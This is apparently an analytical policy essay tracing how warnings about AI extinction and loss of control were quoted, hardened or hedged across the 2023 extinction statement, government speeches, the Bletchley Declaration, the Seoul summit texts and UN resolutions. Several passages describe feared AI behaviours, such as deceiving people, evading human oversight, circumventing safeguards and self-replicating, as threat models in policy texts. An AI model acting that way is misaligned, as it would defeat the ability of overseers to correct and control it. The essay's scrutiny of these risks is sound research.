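
The London survey of researchers' greatest worries had the most respondents of these surveys, 4,260 according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). But according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, only 4% of the people contacted replied, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey.

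Self-selection can make a large difference to estimates of AI risk. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the question's wording had also changed slightly and AI had improved since 2023.

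## From the extinction statement to the Bletchley Declaration, 2023

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its May 2023 statement to one sentence. According to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it can be difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and the organisers hoped a succinct statement would help. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The center also named climate scientists, philosophers and a former president of Estonia among its supporters, and noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

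The signatories agreed only that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to agree on a probability, a date or how AI might kill everyone. Someone who put the chance at 1% over several centuries could sign next to someone who expected extinction within ten years. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), most experts who give such warnings don't claim that the probability is high. People who disagreed had no list to sign, so the signatures show that hundreds of experts held this view, but not what share of the field did.

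People who repeated the claim soon made it stronger. Roose described AI in the New York Times as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, the same change the Center for AI Safety had made in its own headline. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. In further remarks quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *UN Secretary-General recognises existential threat from AI*, he said that governments should take the warnings seriously, but that generative AI must not distract them from the damage digital technology was already doing.

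### The sentence in three speeches

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She introduced it as an example of the "very real threats" from AI and attributed it to hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts". She mentioned nobody who disagreed, so her listeners could have concluded that leading experts were united. She then proposed a body like the IPCC for AI, which would include technology companies as well as scientists and independent experts.

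Nine days later, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted the sentence in his speech to the UN General Assembly. He too attributed it, and he used it to answer anyone who thought such warnings were sensationalist or belonged in science fiction. He then said that governments would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. This hardened the claim, because a few hundred signatures cannot establish a consensus in a plainly divided field. He left the doubters unnamed and did not mention that some of them were experts.

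Dowden also relied on experts selectively, using their authority to show that the danger was serious but not to decide what to do about it. He said that governments could not "hold back the tide" despite "entreaties" from some experts earlier that year, apparently referring to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Yoshua Bengio had signed both that letter and the extinction statement.

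Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, quoted the sentence in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. He attributed it to hundreds of leading experts and added a likelihood and some dissent, both of which the statement lacks. He counted losing control of AI among the "most unlikely but extreme cases", told the public not to lose sleep over it, and mentioned a "real debate" in which some experts thought it would never happen. He left out the experts who thought it likely. His account was still the most accurate of the three, because "unlikely" fits the median estimate of 5% in the surveys of AI authors and he told listeners that experts disagreed.

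All three speeches attributed the warning to its source, but some later accounts of them did not. Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* presents the sentence as Dowden's own words. Druzin and colleagues, citing a Financial Times article, do the same and offer it as evidence that politicians are "waking up to the gravity of the threat". Druzin had signed the original statement. Readers of these accounts would count Dowden as a second source for the warning, although he was only quoting the statement.

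### Company heads and the Security Council

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement, which all three signed. Their joint account, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Readers cannot tell from it who raised existential threats or how likely anyone present thought they were. The account first describes a "potential to positively transform humanity" that depends on the right guardrails, but ends by stating without qualification that AI "will improve life dramatically". Two days after that meeting, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records a conversation about Britain's ambitions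 as a "science and technology superpower".

Experts other than the company heads also had access to Sunak's government. Dowden told the UN that Bengio and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, were working with the government's new AI taskforce.

In July Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to organise the Council's first debate on AI. Security Council Report, in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), had expected Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee to brief the members, and had expected no outcome text. The briefers at the meeting on 18 July were instead Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lets readers compare what they said with how governments responded.

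Clark warned that people could misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons, and that AI systems could behave in ways their developers had not predicted. He compared building these systems to making engines "without understanding the science of combustion". He did not mention extinction. He also argued that governments could not leave AI development to companies like his own, and urged them to build the capacity to test AI systems, including for discrimination.

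Yi Zeng told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He offered a mechanism, which the statement he had signed did not. AI might exploit human weaknesses, he said, and nobody had yet found a way to protect people from that. He thought finding a reason for a superintelligent system to protect humankind might take decades. He also said that existing AI systems had no real understanding and were "not truly intelligent", so he did not think AI had to be intelligent to be dangerous.

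None of the Council's 15 members repeated the word "extinction". Guterres, who spoke before the briefers, came closest when he said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The members' replies varied a good deal:

- Mozambique spoke of "the potential for catastrophic outcomes" and wanted governments to negotiate a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk.
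- Albania said that "some, more alarmist" people had warned of risks to civilisation.
- China wanted to prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to "press the pause button".
- The United States concentrated on disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses.
- Brazil thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security problem, and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly.
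- Russia called the connection between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and said that working out the risks would probably take years.

Mozambique treated existential risk most carefully, because it made the response depend on evidence that governments did not yet have. Albania still attributed the claim to the people making it, but used the attribution to discredit them.

Diplomats usually bring prepared statements to such meetings, so their silence about extinction is weak evidence that Yi Zeng failed to persuade them. They could add to those statements, however, and the Swiss delegate quoted Yi Zeng's remark that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human". The remark came from the same briefing as the warning about extinction, but it was easier to accept and supported Switzerland's call for human-centred AI.

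### What British officials had read

Sunak's government published three papers on AI risks on the day of his speech, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The main one, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the summit. Its reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about existential risk.

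The discussion paper reports disagreement far more fully than any of the speeches. Its passage on loss of control begins with experts who fear that future AI systems will seek more influence, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". According to the paper, many other experts considered loss of control very unlikely, and some argued that attention to such risks distracted from present harms. Many others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility, and experts who thought it likely disagreed about when it might happen. The passage ends by calling loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

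The paper also sets out what experts disagreed about. To reduce human control, an AI system would need both a tendency to do so and the ability to succeed when people tried to stop it. In late 2023 the evidence for the tendency came mostly from laboratory examples of systems pursuing goals their designers had not intended. AI systems had shown early signs of skill at manipulation and hacking, but none could spread and maintain itself on the internet without help. Experts could accept all of this and still disagree about whether later systems would have both the tendency and the ability.

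A second paper came from the Government Office for Science, which had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September (GO-Science, 2023). It concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. But it also reported that many experts saw "very low likelihood and few plausible routes", because an AI system would have to gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off (quoted in The Journal, 2023). The two findings are compatible, but a politician could give very different impressions by quoting only one or the other. Sunak's phrase "most unlikely but extreme" resembles the paper's combination of the two.

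The discussion paper has a notice at the front that it does not represent the position of the government or of its reviewers. It was also less useful to foreign delegations because it was not public until 26 October, a day after officials had hoped to finish the wording of the declaration. British negotiators had a good account of the experts' disagreement while they were drafting, but other governments may not have had it.

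### The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration

On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7 published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which gives more detail on each principle. Its members had begun these negotiations, called the Hiroshima Process, that spring under Japan's presidency. All seven members and the EU then joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, so the same governments accepted two descriptions of AI's dangers within three days.

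| | Hiroshima code of conduct | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | The G7 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Purpose | Tells developers which risks to look for and reduce | States a shared view and plans further cooperation |
| Gravest harm | A chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Control | Models that copy themselves or train other models | "Unintended issues of control" |
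| Present harms | Bias, discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy | Calls for fairness, "bias mitigation" and privacy; notes deceptive content |
| Extinction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Disagreement among experts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The G7 was more specific about control, while the Bletchley governments used the stronger word for harm. The texts' different purposes probably explain much of this. A developer can test whether a model is able to copy itself, but not whether it has "issues of control". Governments can also ask for such a test without agreeing on how likely the danger is. At Bletchley they were describing the risks to one another and to the public, so they needed a general word for how severe the harm could be.

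Neither text obliges companies to do anything, so a government that doubted the danger risked little by accepting either description of it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many researchers consider the international efforts of these years insufficient, partly because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

### Five kinds of change at Bletchley

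The UK government published the declaration on the first day of the summit, and two of its sentences contain most of the experts' warning. According to one, "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The other describes the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", which delegates extended to harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional". The British discussion paper is a good guide to what experts believed at the time, so comparing it with the declaration shows what changed.

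The declaration's most important omission is the disagreement among experts about loss of control, which officials had described as "hotly disputed" in the discussion paper. Delegates acknowledged uncertainty only about the technology, saying that the capabilities of the most advanced models are "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. Readers could easily conclude that experts shared the same doubts, when many were confident and contradicted one another.

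Governments also left "control" undefined. Dowden had spoken of "losing control of the machines themselves" and Sunak of humanity losing control of AI "completely". The Bletchley Declaration refers instead to "issues of control relating to alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The discussion paper treats discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the developers did not intend it. The declaration's phrase could therefore describe anything from an unfair recruitment tool to a system that nobody can switch off.

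The declaration's hedges were most misleading where the evidence was strongest. Delegates wrote of "potential" misuse, although criminals were already using AI to impersonate people's trusted contacts and steal their login details, according to the UK Government's discussion paper. The delegates also noted "the potential for unforeseen risks" from the ability to generate deceptive content. Experts had foreseen those risks for years, and Dowden had told the General Assembly in September that criminals were already using deepfakes to deceive voters. This hedging is distortion, because a reader who relied on the declaration would think that a documented harm was speculative. The "potential" before "catastrophic harm" is easier to defend, because nobody had observed such harm and experts could not agree on how likely it was.

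The discussion paper attributed the claim about catastrophe to "some experts", while the declaration presented it as the governments' own view. Dropping the attribution made the claim look more official and removed the easiest way to tell readers that other experts disagreed.

Besides putting misuse and control in one sentence, governments said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, as if experts worried equally about both. The discussion paper presents AI as likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse. On biological weapons, it reports that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that it was still unclear whether AI models helped people more than a web search did.

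Hardening is the least evident of the five changes. The statement that "there is potential" for catastrophic harm contradicts only experts who thought such harm impossible, and most sceptics thought it just very unlikely. Some readers hardened the declaration afterwards. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described it as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that it showed "international consensus" on significant risks. Both were describing agreement among governments, but anyone who remembered Dowden's "expert consensus" could mistake this for agreement among experts.

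### Why "catastrophic" and not "extinction"

No public document explains why the declaration does not mention extinction. The leaked British draft of 16 October already contained "even catastrophic", so foreign governments did not add that phrase during the last two weeks of negotiation. Nobody has published an earlier draft that mentions extinction, or an account of a delegation asking to remove it. The public record therefore does not show that governments deleted the word, and Britain may never have proposed it.

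Sunak said in his speech that he would "push hard" for the first international statement about the nature of AI's risks, and that he did not want to be "alarmist". Both aims gave Britain good reason to choose a word that other governments would accept. His own science office had also told him that many experts thought an existential threat very unlikely. A plausible inference is that British officials decided against "extinction" before they sent the draft abroad.

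"Catastrophic" was also easier to accept because it was broad. A government that thought runaway AI was science fiction could still believe that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon. Guterres and Mozambique had both used the word in the Security Council, so diplomats had at least heard it applied to AI. An explicit warning of extinction would also have been harder to reconcile with British policy. Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and Dowden had ruled out holding back the technology. Governments that declared extinction possible would have had to explain why they were letting companies continue.

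The evidence for suspecting China, the country at Bletchley most often at odds with Britain and the United States, is poor. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries and found that people in each worried about AI escaping human control. They describe the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk as an "influential minority". Their collection shows that the subject was not taboo in China, but it cannot show how common such views were in either government, because they looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

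Scientists from China and the West went further than their governments in a joint statement they wrote in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories, who included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The governments at Bletchley had gone no further than "serious, even catastrophic" and had given no time frame. The scientists had chosen to meet because they were worried about extreme risks, however, so their statement represents other experts no better than the declaration does.

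People who feared extinction were not necessarily disappointed. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a commenter who noted that the text did not mention an AI takeover or the death of every human, but found the wording slightly better than expected and gave it "maybe B+".

### The argument about present harms

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on speculative existential risks from "frontier" systems, and blamed the influence of the companies that built those systems, which were also helping to shape the rules. They said Britain had marginalised the workers and communities that AI was already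 affecting, for example through automated decisions about jobs and benefits.

Some academics shared the concern about priorities without blaming the companies. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, said governments should deal with existing misuse such as fake news and fraud, and regulating on the basis of "perceived existential threats" would be premature. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, argued in London on the first day of the summit that present harms could feel existential to the people who suffered them, such as an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

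The critics were right that companies had unusual access to Sunak. But in the Security Council debate, the academic raised extinction, while the company's representative talked about misuse, testing and the dangers of corporate power. That does not fit the claim that companies pushed extinction onto the agenda. The Center for AI Safety's press release had also said it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, although its one-sentence statement did not mention them.

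The declaration covers present harms despite concern about extinction and catastrophe. Governments acknowledged "significant risks" in areas of daily life such as housing, employment, education, health and justice. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the issues to address, called them all "critically important" and affirmed the "urgency" of addressing them. These commitments come before the declaration's paragraph on the most advanced models.

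The critics have a better case about emphasis. The paragraph on present harms has about 105 words and the one on frontier AI about 180. Governments called understanding the risks of frontier AI "especially urgent", a stronger phrase than they used for present harms. The list in the paragraph on present harms also consists mostly of remedies. It includes "bias mitigation" and "fairness", but governments nowhere said that AI systems were discriminating against people, although the discussion paper describes how biased models can affect recruitment, lending and healthcare.

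The commitments on frontier AI and present harms differ even more. The UK Government (2025) records that, for frontier AI, governments agreed on an agenda, a research network and further summits, and commissioned an international scientific report. For present harms, they welcomed work already under way elsewhere. One defence of this difference is that other organisations were doing that work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. No comparable forum existed for the dangers of the most advanced models, so a specialised summit could fill a gap without taking anything away from work on present harms. But neither the OECD's principles nor UNESCO's recommendation is binding, and their existence did not mean the problems were solved.

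In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim, that warnings about extinction distract the public. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different dangers.

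Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more in any case. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry about AI, at least shortly after reading a few headlines.

The experiments cannot show whether the same is true of diplomats. A survey participant can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, but a two-day summit has limited time and seats. Britain held a separate roundtable on loss of control, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), and the ministers and experts who attended could not spend that time on another subject. The critics also worried about who had set the agenda, and a host can leave a subject off the agenda without becoming less concerned about it. Testing their claim would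 require records of whom officials consulted, which topics they considered and how they divided their staff and money, before and after the companies' meetings with Sunak.

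## The Seoul summit and the first UN texts, 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which dealt mainly with economic and social development. That month, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. In May, ministers in Seoul described AI systems that might deceive people and copy themselves without permission. The United States accepted both the UN resolution and the Seoul text, so disagreement between governments was not the only reason the two texts differed.

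### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says that the organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and finds some merit in the criticism that this diluted the focus on safety.

Leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). It refers to a "broad range of risks" but does not mention severe harm, catastrophe or loss of control. The leaders "welcome" several other documents but only "note" the safety promises that AI companies had made the same day.

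The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into much more detail. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named two sources of "severe risks". An AI model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit permission.

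| | Leaders' declaration | Ministerial statement | Companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by | Ten countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 16 companies |
| Danger described | A "broad range of risks" | "Severe" risks from weapons and from AI evading oversight | "Severe" risks that could become "intolerable" |
| Who sets the thresholds | Not mentioned | Governments, working with companies and others | Each company |
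| Main promise | Support safety institutes and cooperate on research | Try to have proposals ready for the next summit | Publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, do not build or release a model |

The Seoul ministers did not repeat the word "catastrophic" from the Bletchley Declaration, but they were much clearer about control. They listed behaviours that researchers can test for, whereas governments at Bletchley had written only of "issues of control". One of these behaviours, self-replication, was part of the test that sceptics and worried experts had chosen in 2023 as one of the best for changing their minds.

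This wording is also easier for a sceptic to accept because it is conditional. The ministers said that risks could be severe if a model had certain abilities, but not how likely that was or that experts disagreed about it. The closest they came was acknowledging a need for more "empirical data", which makes the dispute sound like only a shortage of test results.

The ministers attributed severe risks to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. The British discussion paper of 2023 had treated both as necessary for a loss of control, so the word "or" made the ministers' claim stronger than the evidence available to British officials. A model that tries to deceive its users but is bad at it, for example, is a warning sign but hardly a severe risk yet.

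The ministers' plan for thresholds sounded firmer when others described it. The ministers had an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says in its headline summary that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks", and then describes them as agreeing to develop shared thresholds. The Independent reported that countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold" under the agreement. Its readers could have expected a common limit on AI, but governments had agreed only to try to have proposals ready.

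### Where China stood

China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, but it adopted neither government text in Seoul. CSIS notes that the hosts invited it only to the ministerial meeting, so it had no part in the leaders' declaration. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists China among the governments at that meeting, and the Chinese company Tencent among the businesses. The British press release also says China took part in person, but does not list it as a signatory.

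The Seoul ministerial statement names every participating government in its first paragraph, and China is not one of them. Some accounts get this wrong, including the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, which says that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements".

Chinese regulators were using language similar to the Seoul statement's at home, so China may not have rejected the idea of AI escaping human control. Wasil and Durgin quote 2024 security requirements in which China's main cybersecurity standards committee told providers to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". That is close to the list the ministers adopted in Seoul. China may have objected to another part of the statement, to the British and Korean leadership of the process, or to its exclusion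 from the leaders' session. The public evidence does not favour any one of these explanations.

### Why companies accepted firmer wording

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The AGORA policy database reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

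Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions, to check how close its models were to those thresholds, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government accepted a commitment this specific in 2024.

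The companies' freedom to choose their own thresholds is probably the main reason. To agree on a shared threshold, governments first have to agree on how much danger is acceptable. A company that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can set a threshold it never expects to reach, while a more worried competitor can set a lower one, and both can sign the same commitments. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the commitments leave open where the thresholds lie and whether the precautions are sufficient. It calls these aspects "absolutely crucial" but hard to evaluate or to set commitments about.

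Some companies also had little to change because, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), they had been publishing such policies voluntarily since September 2023. For them, the commitments largely described an existing practice that competitors were now asked to adopt.

The promises were also voluntary and left companies discretion. Companies could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why, and they could withhold commercially sensitive details. They also had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved in assessing the risks, but a company could comply by saying that none were. Governments had less discretion, because ministers who called a risk intolerable would have had to explain why no law forbade it.

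Firm wording did not guarantee that companies would follow it. The original sixteen companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit in early 2025. METR's December 2025 list contains twelve companies with published policies, but only ten of them are from that group. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

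The commitments are also weak evidence of what companies believe about AI. Signing shows that a company can imagine a model too dangerous to release, but not that it expects to build one. The company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement had made a stronger claim about the danger, but promised nothing in it about their own models.

### The American resolution

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024 without a vote. The United States led the negotiations. The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, and more than 120 countries eventually co-sponsored it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in an international law journal.

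The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024) defines safe, secure and trustworthy systems as ones that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and "responsible", respect human rights and international law, preserve privacy and support sustainable development. The definition covers a system's whole life, from before its design until it goes out of service.

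This definition does not require that people be able to correct a system or switch it off. A delegation could read "reliable" or "human-centric" as implying this, but could just as easily read those words as referring to accurate results and good service. The resolution does promote "human oversight", and gives the example of reviewing automated decisions. A person might, for instance, reconsider a loan application that a computer has rejected. In Seoul, ministers used the same phrase about AI systems that might deceive their supervisors. Two texts can therefore both support human oversight while addressing quite different problems.

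The definition also applies only to AI "in the non-military domain". This is a large exclusion, since experts in the 2025 Delphi study rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks among the risks most likely to cause a catastrophe. But governments stated the limit openly, so a careful reader would not conclude from the omission of weapons that experts were unconcerned about them.

The preamble lists many risks from improper or malicious uses of AI. Such uses could slow development, widen the gap between countries with and without digital technology, reinforce bias, lead to discrimination, damage the reliability of information and undermine human rights. Only the last item on the list, a greater "potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", could cover catastrophic risks.

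The word "existential" did come up when the Assembly met. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the American representative introduced the text by noting "the many existential challenges posed by artificial intelligence". The wording is a press officer's paraphrase, and the example that follows is AI-generated content that could damage political debate in an election year, so she may have meant only that the challenges were serious. Her speech is therefore poor evidence that the United States wanted to warn of extinction and that other governments prevented it.

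Governments took a firmer position on human rights. In an operative paragraph, they called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. They also asked for measures against "bias encoded in datasets", which treats the bias as existing. The preamble had said only that improper AI "could" lead to discrimination. The firmer wording fits the UN's drafting advice for operative paragraphs.

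### The Chinese resolution

On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China had proposed. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Chinese state news agency report, says that member states held four rounds of consultations on it. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and described the American resolution as "more general". China's own resolution was about capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to use AI.

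The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) reuses much of the March wording but shortens it. The definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI no longer includes privacy, sustainable development or being "responsible". The text doesn't show whether anyone objected to those words or the drafters just wanted a shorter paragraph. The resolution is still limited to non-military AI, and it adds that it "does not touch" military uses.

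The list of risks is also gone. Governments said instead that improper or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". A risk is already only a possibility, so "could" and "potential" each weaken the sentence further. By contrast, they stated without hedging that the AI divide between and within countries "continue[s] to widen", and called eradicating poverty "the greatest global challenge for sustainable development".

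Another sentence says that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter "could hinder the development and innovation of artificial intelligence". It names no country or action. Fu had strongly criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, so China may have had such measures in mind. The United States could accept the sentence because it does not consider its own restrictions unlawful. This imprecision, of a kind Biniaz found in climate agreements, allowed the two rivals to support the same resolution.

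### A different priority

The strong emphasis on development is not necessarily a distortion, because a resolution about helping poor countries use AI makes no claim about the probability of extinction. A government can take that probability seriously and still think the General Assembly should spend its time on access to AI. According to the first draft of the Global Digital Compact, which governments were negotiating that year, 2.6 billion people had no internet connection. For the governments of those people, missing the benefits of AI may be a more immediate danger than losing control of it.

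Developing countries also had reason to think that nobody else would raise the subject. In 2023 Guterres appointed 39 experts to an advisory body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The report found that 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's membership, belonged to none of the important recent initiatives on governing AI, according to a UN article copied by the Longterm Wiki. Only seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one. The leaders' session in Seoul had ten countries, so a government that wanted to discuss unequal access had a much better chance at the UN.

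The two priorities are compatible. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group of mostly Chinese experts, has one chapter on major global risks and another on giving all countries equal access to AI. It describes differences in countries' levels of development and "governance priorities" as obstacles to cooperation. One of the group's leaders, Yi Zeng, had warned the Security Council two years earlier that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

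This defence works well for the Chinese resolution, whose title shows that it is about capacity-building, though the phrase "could pose potential risks" is misleading about fraud and discrimination that had already happened. The defence is weaker for the American resolution, which has "safe" in its title, defines the word, and lists risks in a way that looks fairly complete. Someone who read only the American resolution would probably not guess that many AI researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously, or that others strongly disagreed with them.

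The American list includes false information, which worried most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI authors. Governments left out loss of control, which many of the same researchers took seriously, and the disagreement among experts. A sentence in the preamble could have reported that disagreement without weakening the text's focus on development.

The leaders in Seoul later said that the American resolution had "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". Both groups of governments wanted safeguards, but those in New York had agreed mainly on protecting rights, privacy and access. The praise could suggest that the whole UN had endorsed the summits' original concerns about the most advanced models.

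### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as part of a wider UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, data, human rights online and AI. Several of its drafts are public, so readers can see some of what negotiators removed.

The zero draft, a starting text for negotiation, proposed a scientific panel on AI that would report every six months and, "as necessary, provide early warning" (Digital Watch, *Global Digital Compact*). It also said that international governance should "promote scientific consensus". The first revision kept the panel's reports but dropped the six-month schedule and the early warnings. It also kept "scientific consensus", but the phrase is not in the adopted text.

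Losing the task of issuing early warnings weakened the panel, because its scientists could have drawn attention to a new danger without waiting for the next scheduled report or a request from governments. But dropping "scientific consensus" may have been an improvement. AI experts had no consensus on the gravest risks, and a panel told to promote one might have hidden its members' disagreements behind vague sentences, as some IPCC authors had done.

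The negotiators also removed a link between the UN and the AI summits. The zero draft proposed an annual dialogue that would include experts from governments' AI safety institutes and promote standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits". The AI section of the first revision does not mention those summits and refers instead to the AI for Good Summit, an annual UN event. Most UN members had not taken part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits, so they had little reason to promote standards that other countries had written.

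The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports that successive revisions made the text increasingly vague to secure consensus. The changes to the AI section partly support this, but one of them made the wording more specific. The zero draft set out to govern "emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence". The second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), put AI first, and the objective in the third, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), named only AI. The third revision went out under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects before a deadline.

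### What the scientists agreed on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists outside official negotiations, where they can speak for themselves without their governments' approval. Besides Bengio and Yao, the signatories of the Beijing statement of March 2024 included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. They compared the task to the cooperation that had helped to prevent nuclear war, and said that the risks from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly as AI approached or passed human intelligence.

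The Dialogues' first statement, in 2023, was more specific about what to do. As quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the scientists proposed "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, including all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

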